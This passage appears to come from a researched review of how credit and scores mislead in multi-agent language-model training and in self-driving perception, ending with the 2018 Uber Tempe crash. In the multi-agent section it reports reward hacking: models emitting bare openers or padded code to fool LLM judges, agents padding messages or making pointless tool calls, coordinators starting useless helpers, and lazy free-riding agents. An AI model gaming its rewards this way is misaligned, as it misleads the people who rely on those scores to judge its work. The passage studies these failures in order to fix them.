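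In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the reasoning agent became lazy under this training, often returning a blank or repeating what the other agent had written. To measure each agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues prevented the model from attending to one step and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero. Accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH500 went from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after, a loss of three problems.

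Training raised the two-agent team's average across seven tests from 50.2% to 52.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model. But a single agent working alone, trained on the same kind of reward, reached 55.1%.

A shared reward permits free riding because an idle agent gets the same credit as a busy one. Zhang and colleagues identify a more specific cause in the training objective. ReMA divides each turn's contribution to the update by the number of turns in the attempt, so that long attempts don't dominate the training. Suppose two attempts reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn of the short attempt counts for 1/2 and each turn of the long one for 1/6. Unless something else offsets this, training reinforces the choices in the short attempt three times as strongly. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so this bias favored them.

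Zhang and colleagues write that the bias also favors short attempts when the answer is wrong. Their formula implies the opposite, because dividing by a smaller T also increases the penalty on each turn. The bias toward laziness should therefore come from successful attempts.

Their remedy removes the division by T, adds a reward for influence on the next step, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. With these changes, the average rose to 58.4%, above the single agent's. Removing the division was not enough by itself. On a set of olympiad problems, the full method scored 52.3%, compared with 47.9% when the division stayed in and 45.3% without the influence reward. The influence reward has a weakness, since a misleading message can influence the next step as much as a helpful one.

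The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reports that work on a method called Dr. MAS found that training becomes unstable when it compares every agent's reward with one common average. To address this, Dr. MAS compares each agent's rewards with that agent's own average.

### Credit for each agent's contribution

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a Thinker, which writes out reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and gives the final answer. As with the difference reward in the bar problem, the Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the score the Solver gets without help. The credit is zero if the Solver would have been right anyway, and negative if the Thinker's reasoning changed a right answer to a wrong one. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so its reward combines the team's score with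 the score it gets alone.

The results were mixed. With the same training algorithm, counterfactual credit beat a shared reward in 13 of 18 combinations of model and test. On MATH500, it scored higher with all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. But on the AMC23 competition problems, one model scored 45.0% with counterfactual credit, compared with 57.5% with a shared reward and 55.0% before training. With a second training algorithm, counterfactual credit did better in four comparisons, worse in three and the same in three. These are single runs, and the two methods did not use equal amounts of computing, because counterfactual credit needs extra scoring during training. Li and colleagues do not claim that it is better in general.

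Ben-Gal and Tong's analysis helps explain why the gains are modest. Like the difference reward, counterfactual credit leaves the average direction of an agent's training unchanged, so it can help only by reducing noise. Noise matters more in larger teams. In their experiments on grade-school math, teams of nine agents learned faster with a contribution signal than with a shared reward, but there was no clear difference for teams of three.

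They also show that rewarding only the agent whose answer the system uses can reward an agent that adds nothing. Suppose a router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's the rest. When both answers are right, agent 1 earns 0.8 on average, even though the system would have been right without it. Agent 1 can also increase its reward by getting the router to pick it more often, even if the answers get no better.

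Another approach uses the Shapley value, a concept from game theory that averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies it to teams of planners and workers. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose a scheme for a planner, a database agent and an analyst. The scheme replaces absent agents with a fixed substitute, computes each agent's Shapley value, and divides it among that agent's messages. The paper reports no experiments.

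The credits can reward harmful changes, even though they look fair because they add up exactly to the team's score. Suppose the full team scores 1.0, the database agent and analyst score 0.6 without the planner, and every other group scores 0. The Shapley values are 0.13 for the planner and 0.43 for each of the others. If the database agent then changes its behavior so that it and the analyst score 0.9 without the planner, but the full team scores only 0.95, its Shapley value rises to 0.47 while the team gets worse. Subtracting the score of the team without the database agent avoids this, because the agent's credit then falls from 1.0 to 0.95. Under Ben-Gal and Tong's theory, when the method deletes agents, only the comparison between the full team and the team without one agent is guaranteed to train that agent in the right direction.

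### When the global score is the problem

All of these methods fit the parts to a global score, so they inherit its faults. Optimas, for example, was tested on HotpotQA using an F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer and penalizes extra words. If the reference is "Frank Capra", then "Frank Capra" scores 1 and "It was directed by Frank Capra" scores 0.5, although both are correct. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues found that a local reward had learned to score short outputs higher, and that the prompt selected using it limited output length. They reasonably present this as evidence that the local rewards are easy to interpret. But some of the gain on HotpotQA may come from shorter answers rather than better ones, and the F1 score can't distinguish the two.

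SysDPO's picture experiment has a similar weakness, because it used the same automatic scorer to rank the training examples and evaluate the results. A picture that was wrongly scored too high would count as a success in both training and evaluation. Human ratings of the pictures would have been a held-out measure.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) works out how the choice of team score affects what agents learn to report. An agent is deciding whether to add a claim to its team's collection, and believes the claim is true with probability q. If the score is recall, the share of all true findings that the team reports, adding the claim raises the expected score whenever q is above zero, so agents learn to report almost anything. Under F1, which also penalizes false claims, adding it raises the expected score only if q is greater than half the team's current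 F1. If the score instead adds one point for each true claim and subtracts c points for each false one, q must exceed c/(1 + c), which is one half when c is 1. Dividing the credit more accurately doesn't change these thresholds.

When a language model judge assigns the global score, training can produce outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a model that, during training, ended up producing only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step". The judge consistently accepted them, although it had the correct answer for comparison. During training for *Gaia2* (2026), a test of AI assistants, an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to pass them wrongly. Adding a style check stopped this.

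Each added component reward is another score that agents can learn to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists agents that pad their messages to get higher ratings from a judge and agents that make pointless tool calls because each successful call earns a reward. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained a coordinating agent with extra rewards for running helpers in parallel and for having them finish their tasks. A coordinator can increase the first reward by starting helpers that do nothing useful. Moonshot reduced both rewards to zero over the course of training, leaving only the reward for completing the overall task.

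## Object detectors for self-driving cars scored by average precision

Developers of a language-model pipeline can run the whole pipeline on a few hundred questions after each change to a part. Testing a self-driving car this way is slow, expensive and possibly dangerous. Developers therefore usually test an object detector alone, on recorded sensor data, and compare its output with objects that people have labeled. This is open-loop evaluation, because the detector's output can't affect what happens next. In closed-loop evaluation, the whole system drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions change the situations it encounters.

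### How average precision works

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "car", and a confidence. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) describes how average precision (AP) turns this list into a score. For each class, the evaluation software matches boxes to real objects that they overlap closely enough. Each object can match only one box, the most confident of those that qualify. Unmatched boxes count as false positives.

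The software then goes down the list from the most confident box to the least. At each step it computes precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over all classes.

*Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a scene contains four cars and the detector returns four boxes, the first three of them correct. The example also includes eight extra boxes, which are slightly shifted copies of the first four with lower confidence.

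| Box, by confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | No | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 to 7 | No | 0.43 after box 7 | 0.75 |
| 8 | Yes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 9 to 12 | No | 0.33 after box 12 | 1.00 |

With only the first four boxes, AP is 3 × 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.75. The wrong box does not lower AP because it comes last. If it had come first, precision would never have risen above 0.75, and AP would have been 0.56 under the usual convention, which assigns each recall level the highest precision reached at that level or a higher one.

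One of the copies happens to fit the car that the detector had missed, which adds 0.25 × 0.50 and raises AP to 0.875. But the other seven new boxes are wrong, so the share of correct boxes falls from three quarters to one third of the full twelve. The F1 score, which balances precision and recall over the full list, falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

Boxes added at the bottom of the ranking can't lower AP, because they don't affect the credit for the boxes above them. They raise AP if any of them is correct. In practice, the ranking covers the whole dataset, so a duplicate lowers AP if its confidence is higher than that of a correct box in another image.

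### Hedging

Jena and colleagues call these extra guesses hedged predictions. Earlier researchers had shown that nonsensical predictions could raise AP on a test with very many categories. *Beyond mAP* showed that well-known models already made hedged predictions on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. These models outline each object pixel by pixel, a task called instance segmentation, but AP works the same way for outlines as for boxes.

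Spatial hedging produces several slightly different outlines of one object, while category hedging gives one outline several labels, such as both "car" and "truck". Both can happen without anyone cheating, because training encourages neighboring parts of a network to predict the same object. A later step is supposed to remove the duplicates, but newer versions often lower a duplicate's confidence instead of deleting it and keep everything above a very low cutoff, such as 0.001 in one popular method. In one comparison, switching to such a version added 5 correct detections and 286 false positives. Replacing the answer "background" with the model's second guess raised the mAP of another model, DETR, by two points, although it then reported 100 objects in every image.

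Jena and colleagues proposed a measure for each kind of hedging. Duplicate Confusion adds up how strongly predictions of the same class overlap, weighted by their confidence. A model that predicts nothing scores a perfect zero, so the measure is useless by itself. Naming Error is the average number of wrongly labeled predictions per real object.

To remove hedges, the researchers compared each prediction with a separate map that assigns every pixel to a category. Once a prediction has claimed its pixels, a near-copy finds too few left and is deleted. They added this step to a model called SOLOv2, along with a new way of ranking its predictions:

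| | SOLOv2 | With hedges removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| F1 | 20.8 | 43.3 |
| Duplicate Confusion | 64.1 | 2.0 |
| Naming Error | 1.13 | 0.94 |

A developer choosing by AP would have kept the original, even though F1 more than doubled and the outlines fitted about as well as before. Some of the AP was probably lost on real objects that only low-confidence predictions had found, so a user who can tolerate many false alarms might also prefer the original.

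A car's planning module can't work with a hundred guesses per image, so engineers must choose a confidence cutoff and discard every box below it. Average precision (AP) gives credit for boxes at every confidence level, including those the planner will never receive. Oksuz and colleagues show three detectors with very different faults and exactly the same AP, and propose an alternative score that can also be used to find the best cutoff for each class.

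### Errors that matter to the planner

Even when a detector doesn't hedge, AP ignores the consequences of its errors. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 meters away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 meters straight ahead. Missing a pedestrian can lower mAP more than missing a car, but only because mAP averages over classes and the pedestrian class is smaller. Missing a pedestrian on the road ahead still counts the same as missing one on a distant sidewalk.

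*EPSM* (2025) constructs a case in which a car approaches an intersection and its detector misses a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. Over 28 frames, a score based on the danger from each object falls from 0.74 to 0.04. F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector detects most of the other objects.

The direction of an error also matters. In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) started with perfect detections, added one kind of error at a time, and had a planner drive in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator where a higher driving score is better.

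| Error added to perfect detections | mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.928 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too close | 83.2 | 0.935 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too far away | 83.3 | 0.858 |
| Objects beyond 20 m placed 0.6 m too far away | 77.3 | 0.925 |
| Objects rotated by 45 degrees | 100 | 0.654 |
| Detections half a second late | 100 | 0.898 |

Placing nearby objects too close made the car slightly safer and placing them too far away made it noticeably less safe, but mAP was almost the same for both errors. The error with the lowest mAP hardly affected the driving. Rotating the boxes did the most damage but left mAP at 100, because this version of the score matches boxes by the distance between their centers and ignores their orientation.

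A half-second delay also matters, because traffic keeps moving while the detector computes. Tanaka and colleagues propose a latency-aware average precision (AP), which compares predicted boxes with where objects will be when the detector finishes. On one graphics card, replacing a laser-only detector with a slower one that also used cameras lowered the latency-aware score from 53.6 to 49.2, but a team working only on ordinary mean AP would count the replacement as progress because that score rose from 64.3 to 68.4.

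### Comparing plans

A detector's score can be made to reflect the consequences of its errors by measuring how much they change the car's plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) introduced the best-known measure of this kind, planning KL-divergence (PKL), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. Given a map and the positions of objects over the past two seconds, the network assigns a probability to each place the car might be at several moments in roughly the next four seconds.

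To score a detector, they run this planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then compare the two sets of probabilities:

PKL = Σ over future moments of D(p ‖ q), where D(p ‖ q) = Σ p·log(p/q)

Here p is the probability of a position given the true objects, and q is the probability of the same position given the detections. A perfect detector scores zero, and higher scores are worse.

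Suppose a planner considers one future moment and only two positions for the car, stopped before a crosswalk or beyond it. With a pedestrian in view, the planner gives these positions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probabilities switch to 0.1 and 0.9, D is 0.9·log(9) + 0.1·log(1/9) = 1.76. If it misses a distant parked car instead and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, D is only 0.002.

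Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), named after a widely used driving dataset. Half of NDS is mAP, and the other half measures how accurate the matched boxes are in position, size, direction, speed and other attributes. The researchers deleted five vehicles from each scene. PKL was worse if the missing vehicles were close or fast, while NDS hardly changed.

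Philion and colleagues also asked people recruited online which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous. In the 75 scenes they chose, PKL and NDS disagreed, and 79% of the 730 responses agreed with PKL. This is evidence that PKL matches people's sense of danger better than NDS does when the two scores conflict, but the test did not measure crashes. The errors were also artificial, and some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task. Philion and colleagues do not recommend relying on PKL alone. For example, it ignores people on the sidewalk whom a robotaxi may need to notice.

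The main objection to PKL is that a different plan isn't always a worse one. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) illustrates this with traffic cones. A car that detects a cone where there is none may make a long but harmless detour, which changes the plan a great deal. If the car misjudges a real cone, a slight change in its path may be enough to make it hit the cone. PKL can also be near zero when an error makes the chosen path look much worse to the planner but no other path looks better.

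Their alternative, TIP, uses the values the planner assigns to its possible actions. For the action that is best given the true objects, TIP computes how much the detection errors reduce its advantage over each other action, and takes the largest reduction. In one test, a car whose planner avoids hard braking approaches a stationary obstacle at 14 meters per second and needs about 30 meters to stop. PKL's penalty for missing the obstacle grows as the obstacle gets closer, while TIP's is largest at 30 meters, because at 20 or 25 meters the car would have crashed even if it had detected the obstacle.

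TIP resembles the difference reward from the bar problem, since it penalizes the detector only for harm that a perfect detector would have prevented. It also shares the limitation that the score depends on the rest of the system. Li and Yang warn that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner, and that the planner needs thorough testing first. They asked ten human drivers to judge 258 pairs of scenarios, and where TIP and PKL disagreed, the drivers preferred TIP by 61% to 39%.

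### Sixteen detectors in a simulator

The case against AP so far consists mostly of constructed examples and human judgments. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested whether a car drives better when its detector has a better score. They trained eight types of laser-based detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, giving 16 detectors. They used each as the perception module of the same car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and kept the tracker, planner and controller the same. The car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometers each in dense traffic.

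The researchers then calculated how closely each detection score correlated with two closed-loop results: the number of collisions and CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. They ignored the sign of the correlation, so a value of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship in either direction.

| Detection score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
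|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| AP weighted by accuracy of direction | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Change in the planned path's endpoint | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Ordinary AP did well, and better than the two planner-based scores. This is the strongest evidence for AP, and it means the examples of misleading scores can't show how often AP misleads in practice. The planner-based scores measured only the distance between two planned paths, so the result fits Li and Yang's objection that a changed plan isn't necessarily worse. The study did not test PKL or TIP.

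Sixteen detectors are too few to distinguish between close correlations. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.62 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.852, and about 0.47 to 0.92 for 0.784. The detectors also came in related pairs, and half of them were only half trained. This probably widened the range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Developers, however, often have to choose between two detectors that are nearly equal.

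Schreier and colleagues emphasize that they used only one planner, and that another might depend on different information about objects. Their setup also left little room for hedging, because the car ignored detections with confidence below 0.3, removed overlapping boxes, and passed an object to the planner only after tracking it for four frames in a row. Nobody had adjusted these detectors to exploit AP, so the study provides little evidence about how well the correlation would hold if someone did.

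Giving nearby objects more weight raised AP's correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. The researchers attribute this to the weighted score favoring cautious cars, which have fewer collisions but complete less of the route. The best component score therefore depends on whether developers want to predict collisions or the driving score.

### Scores weighted for safety

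*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) concluded that safety-aware testing of perception was still an open problem. A draft of UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, required evidence about perception to include at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, and let the manufacturer choose any further measures.

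*Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a predicted box, as seen from the car, must completely cover the real object and be no farther away than the object. A detector could meet this requirement by placing every box directly in front of the car, but the car would then never move. Liao and colleagues point this out and keep the usual accuracy scores alongside their own.

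*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, a 2026 paper by the same group, averages NDS with a graded version of this requirement. It reports that the correlation with collision rate in the group's earlier closed-loop simulations was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS and 0.925 for the combined score. The result supports weighting for safety, although the group that designed the score also ran the test. The correlation for mAP was much lower than the 0.903 for AP in Schreier and colleagues' study, so its value as a predictor seems to vary with the detectors and the simulation.

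The paper also reports a gain that nearly disappears under a safety-weighted score. For objects visible from the car, adding roadside laser sensors to those on the car raised mAP from 57.0 to 67.5. With a matching rule that penalizes boxes placed too far away, mAP rose only from 55.1 to 55.8. The roadside sensors helped the detector find objects, but it tended to place them slightly too far from the car.

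In another experiment, the researchers changed only the detection term in SparseDrive's training loss, to emphasize the side of each object nearest the car. Averaged over ten training runs, the rate of planned collisions fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while NDS fell from 52.4 to 51.5. A team selecting models by NDS would have rejected the version with fewer collisions. However, this open-loop test compared planned paths with recorded traffic, so other drivers could not react and the car never had to recover from its own mistakes.

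Kaul and colleagues instead express errors in terms of braking. If the other object keeps a constant speed, the braking needed to avoid it is

a = v² / (2(R − v·t))

where v is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 meters per second, a missed car 10 meters ahead requires braking at 7.1 m/s², which is an emergency stop. At 50 meters, it requires only 1.1 m/s². For false detections, they add up the speed the car would lose by braking for something that isn't there.

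On one dataset, the detector CenterPoint produced 40,172 false car detections and a rival system, AB3DMOT, produced 36,239, when the researchers counted each one once, however long it lasted. But CenterPoint's would have caused a third less unnecessary braking, because they tended to disappear sooner. On a second dataset, CenterPoint's would have caused more unnecessary braking than AB3DMOT's.

Between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for danger. The method also wrongly flagged many of the remaining errors as dangerous, because it has no information about where the lanes are. On the first dataset, roughly 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were not in the self-driving car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding cases worth investigating, but say these cannot replace closed-loop testing.

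### When a detector's score is a fair stand-in

Schreier and colleagues' correlations are compatible with Tanaka and colleagues' counterexamples. As an ordinary detector improves, it usually gets better at many things, including finding near and far objects and estimating their position and direction, so any reasonable score will track the others and driving will improve too. Tanaka and colleagues deliberately broke this link by adding one error at a time. Optimization can also break it when a developer or a training algorithm finds a change that raises only AP, such as keeping more duplicates or using a slower model.

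AP is a fair stand-in for driving performance when the detectors differ widely in quality, nobody has tuned them to the details of the score, and the rest of the car stays the same. It should also include only the boxes that the planner will receive, and score them against the scene at the moment they arrive. Changing the planner means rechecking the correlation between AP and driving performance, because the new planner may be sensitive to different errors.

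AP is too weak a measure for choosing between two similar detectors or judging whether a car is safe. Its correlation of 0.805 with driving scores leaves about 35% of the variation in those scores unexplained, even across detectors of very different quality. The main reason to use it anyway is speed. In Schreier and colleagues' study, computing the detection scores took about four minutes, while driving the test routes took three days per detector. A sensible compromise is to use AP to discard clearly inferior detectors, then drive the test routes with each of the finalists.

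## The Uber test-car crash in Tempe in 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 107 meters away. The software tracked her until the impact, but it never identified her as a pedestrian and never braked hard.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transportation accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a Volvo XC90. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph on a preset route, with one operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

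### How the software lost track of her

The perception module labeled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and the software used that label to predict the object's movement. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. It did not assume that pedestrians outside a crosswalk would cross the road, but it could predict a crossing from a person's movement if it kept labeling that person a pedestrian.

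The software also used an object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to predict its path. But whenever the object's label changed, the software discarded this history and treated the object as new.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
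| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was crossing from the left. For about four seconds, the system treated her as either a stationary object outside the car's lane or a vehicle moving along the next lane. Neither was a threat, so the planning module did not plan to avoid her. The car began slowing slightly in that time, but only for a planned right turn. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the module planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking toward. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked.

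Her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the software kept discarding them. Keeping them might not have been enough, because until the last 1.5 seconds, the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane whenever a label lasted long enough to build up a short history of her positions.

The NTSB does not say why Uber discarded the history. One plausible reason is that a changed label can mean the tracker has confused two objects, in which case the old positions belong to something else. Standard detection scores such as average precision would not have revealed the problem, because they measure the accuracy of boxes and labels, not what the next module does when a label changes.

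The danger of hitting a jaywalker was foreseeable. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training included practice handling such encounters.

### Why the car did not brake

The software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. That second quantity is called jerk, and its limit was 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software followed these steps:

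1. For one second, it held back any braking it had planned. Uber called this action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.
2. If the hazard remained and braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

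Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the one-second delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers. Suppressing false alarms was therefore an explicit goal of this part of the software, and a reasonable one, since braking hard for something that isn't there can injure passengers or cause the car behind to hit the test car. Uber's fleet had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The report does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

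The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the software did not alert the operator then. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the limits. It sounded its first alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the slowdown may not have begun. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The effect of the delay can be roughly separated from that of the limits using the recorded speeds. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 meters from the point of impact. Tempe police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 meters if the brakes had taken full effect instantly. Real brakes take time to build up force, so a collision was likely by then, but it could have happened at a much lower speed.

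Removing the delay alone would have helped little. Under the jerk limit, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build to 7 m/s², which was longer than the time left. The car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With the higher jerk limit that Uber later adopted, the same calculation gives 20 to 25 mph. Earlier recognition would have made the most difference. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was almost 50 meters away, and it could have stopped in a little over 40 meters without exceeding either of its original limits.

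The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because both companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. These results may be optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was traveling at about 43 mph, the top of the system's stated speed range for detecting pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and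 a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The design choices failed together because each relied on another part of the system to cover its weakness. Gentle braking limits are adequate if the prediction module gives early warning, but discarded histories and wrong goals delayed that warning. The one-second delay is tolerable if the operator is ready to brake, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. Switching off Volvo's system is safe if the replacement is at least as good, but NTSB found it was worse in some respects. As in the invented emergency monitor, a stricter filter against false alarms also blocked a response to a real emergency.

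### The operator and the Board's findings

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system, because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, on which she was streaming a television show. She looked down toward the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

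The Board said three failures at Uber contributed to the crash: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less closely when it rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The Board also listed two other contributing factors: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transportation department didn't oversee testing sufficiently.

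The Board found that designing the software not to brake when a crash was unavoidable increased the risks of testing on public roads, as did switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing its abilities. These findings are separate from the statement of probable cause, which does not explicitly mention the software's design.

Uber had removed another safeguard about five months earlier, in the fall of 2017. Its test cars used to carry two people, one to watch the road and one to record notable events on a laptop, but Uber gave both jobs to a single operator. It told investigators that a new tablet had simplified the recording and that the change let it put more cars on the road. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) describes an email in which manager Robbie Miller complained to the project's leaders about poorly trained or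 vetted operators and asked them to restore the second person.

Uber had never disciplined the operator and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The award criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measures attention to the road. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash.

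### Ride quality as a target

Press reports from before the crash show that Uber measured ride quality and counted hard braking against it. Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* describes an internal report on one week in March 2017. Uber recorded how far its cars drove between operator interventions and between "bad experiences", which included braking too hard, jerking or otherwise startling passengers. On one Arizona road, the cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions and 2 miles between bad experiences.

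Uber also counted "critical" interventions, in which the system handed back control or the operator took over to prevent a likely collision. On a second route, the cars drove 449 miles that week without one. According to Highways Magazine's *Self-driving Ubers "need intervention every mile"* (2017), which quotes the technology site Recode, Uber's "rider experience" figures combined the number of takeovers with the smoothness of the ride. This aggregate score allows compensation if a smoother ride can offset more takeovers.

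Uber wanted its Arizona cars to average 13 miles between interventions, but as of March 2018 they were having trouble doing so, according to the New York Times report *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018). Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California, but the two figures are not directly comparable because, as Anand points out, Waymo's official count excluded many thousands of routine handovers each year.

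Other reports connect the braking settings to a demonstration for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. In *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, Matousek and Bort cite employees and documents that describe a ride planned for about April 2018, and report that the unit turned off emergency braking features partly to impress him. Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault* summarizes a longer Business Insider investigation, in which engineers described pressure to "tune" the car for a smoother ride. Drawing on the same investigation, Brad Templeton writes in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, on the blog 4brad, that the instruction was to have no more than one incident per demonstration in which the car did something stupid, such as braking for an obstacle that wasn't there.

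These reports differ from the NTSB's explanation, which does not mention the demonstration. According to the NTSB, Uber used the one-second delay because of false alarms and switched off Volvo's system because of technical conflicts. Both accounts may be true, since avoiding false alarms makes a car safer in some situations and also makes a demonstration go better. In the press accounts, "emergency braking" could mean either Volvo's system or hard braking by Uber's own software.

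The software treated Herzberg as a real object but predicted the wrong path for her. An early report in The Information, a technology news site, said the software had classified her as a "false positive", something it could safely ignore. 4brad's *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver* points out that this claim is missing from the Board's preliminary report, and the final timeline does not support it either.

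### Trade-off or metric gaming

The official record shows that Uber badly managed a trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards, not that it gamed a metric. The NTSB describes no score that Uber raised by suppressing braking, and reducing false alarms does improve how a car drives. On 4brad, Templeton makes a similar point, that every driver, human or software, has to decide what not to brake for. He thinks Uber could have tuned the car this way with good safety drivers, but he finds it hard to see why the software didn't alert the operator to a probable obstacle.

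The press reports come closer to metric gaming. If engineers made the car brake less so that a short ride would seem smoother, they could improve the ride as a measure of progress without making the car better at recognizing hazards. But these reports do not identify which setting changed, when, or which score rose as a result. They rely largely on unnamed employees, and the most detailed claims here come from summaries of the original investigation.

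The internal metrics created an incentive to suppress braking, although there is no evidence that anyone acted on it for that reason. Braking less often reduces the number of bad experiences. If the car also ignores real hazards, an attentive operator has to take over more often, which worsens the intervention count. But if the operator is inattentive and the car misses a hazard without hitting anything, neither score changes. The intervention count therefore measured safety only to the extent that operators watched the road, and Uber rarely checked whether they did.

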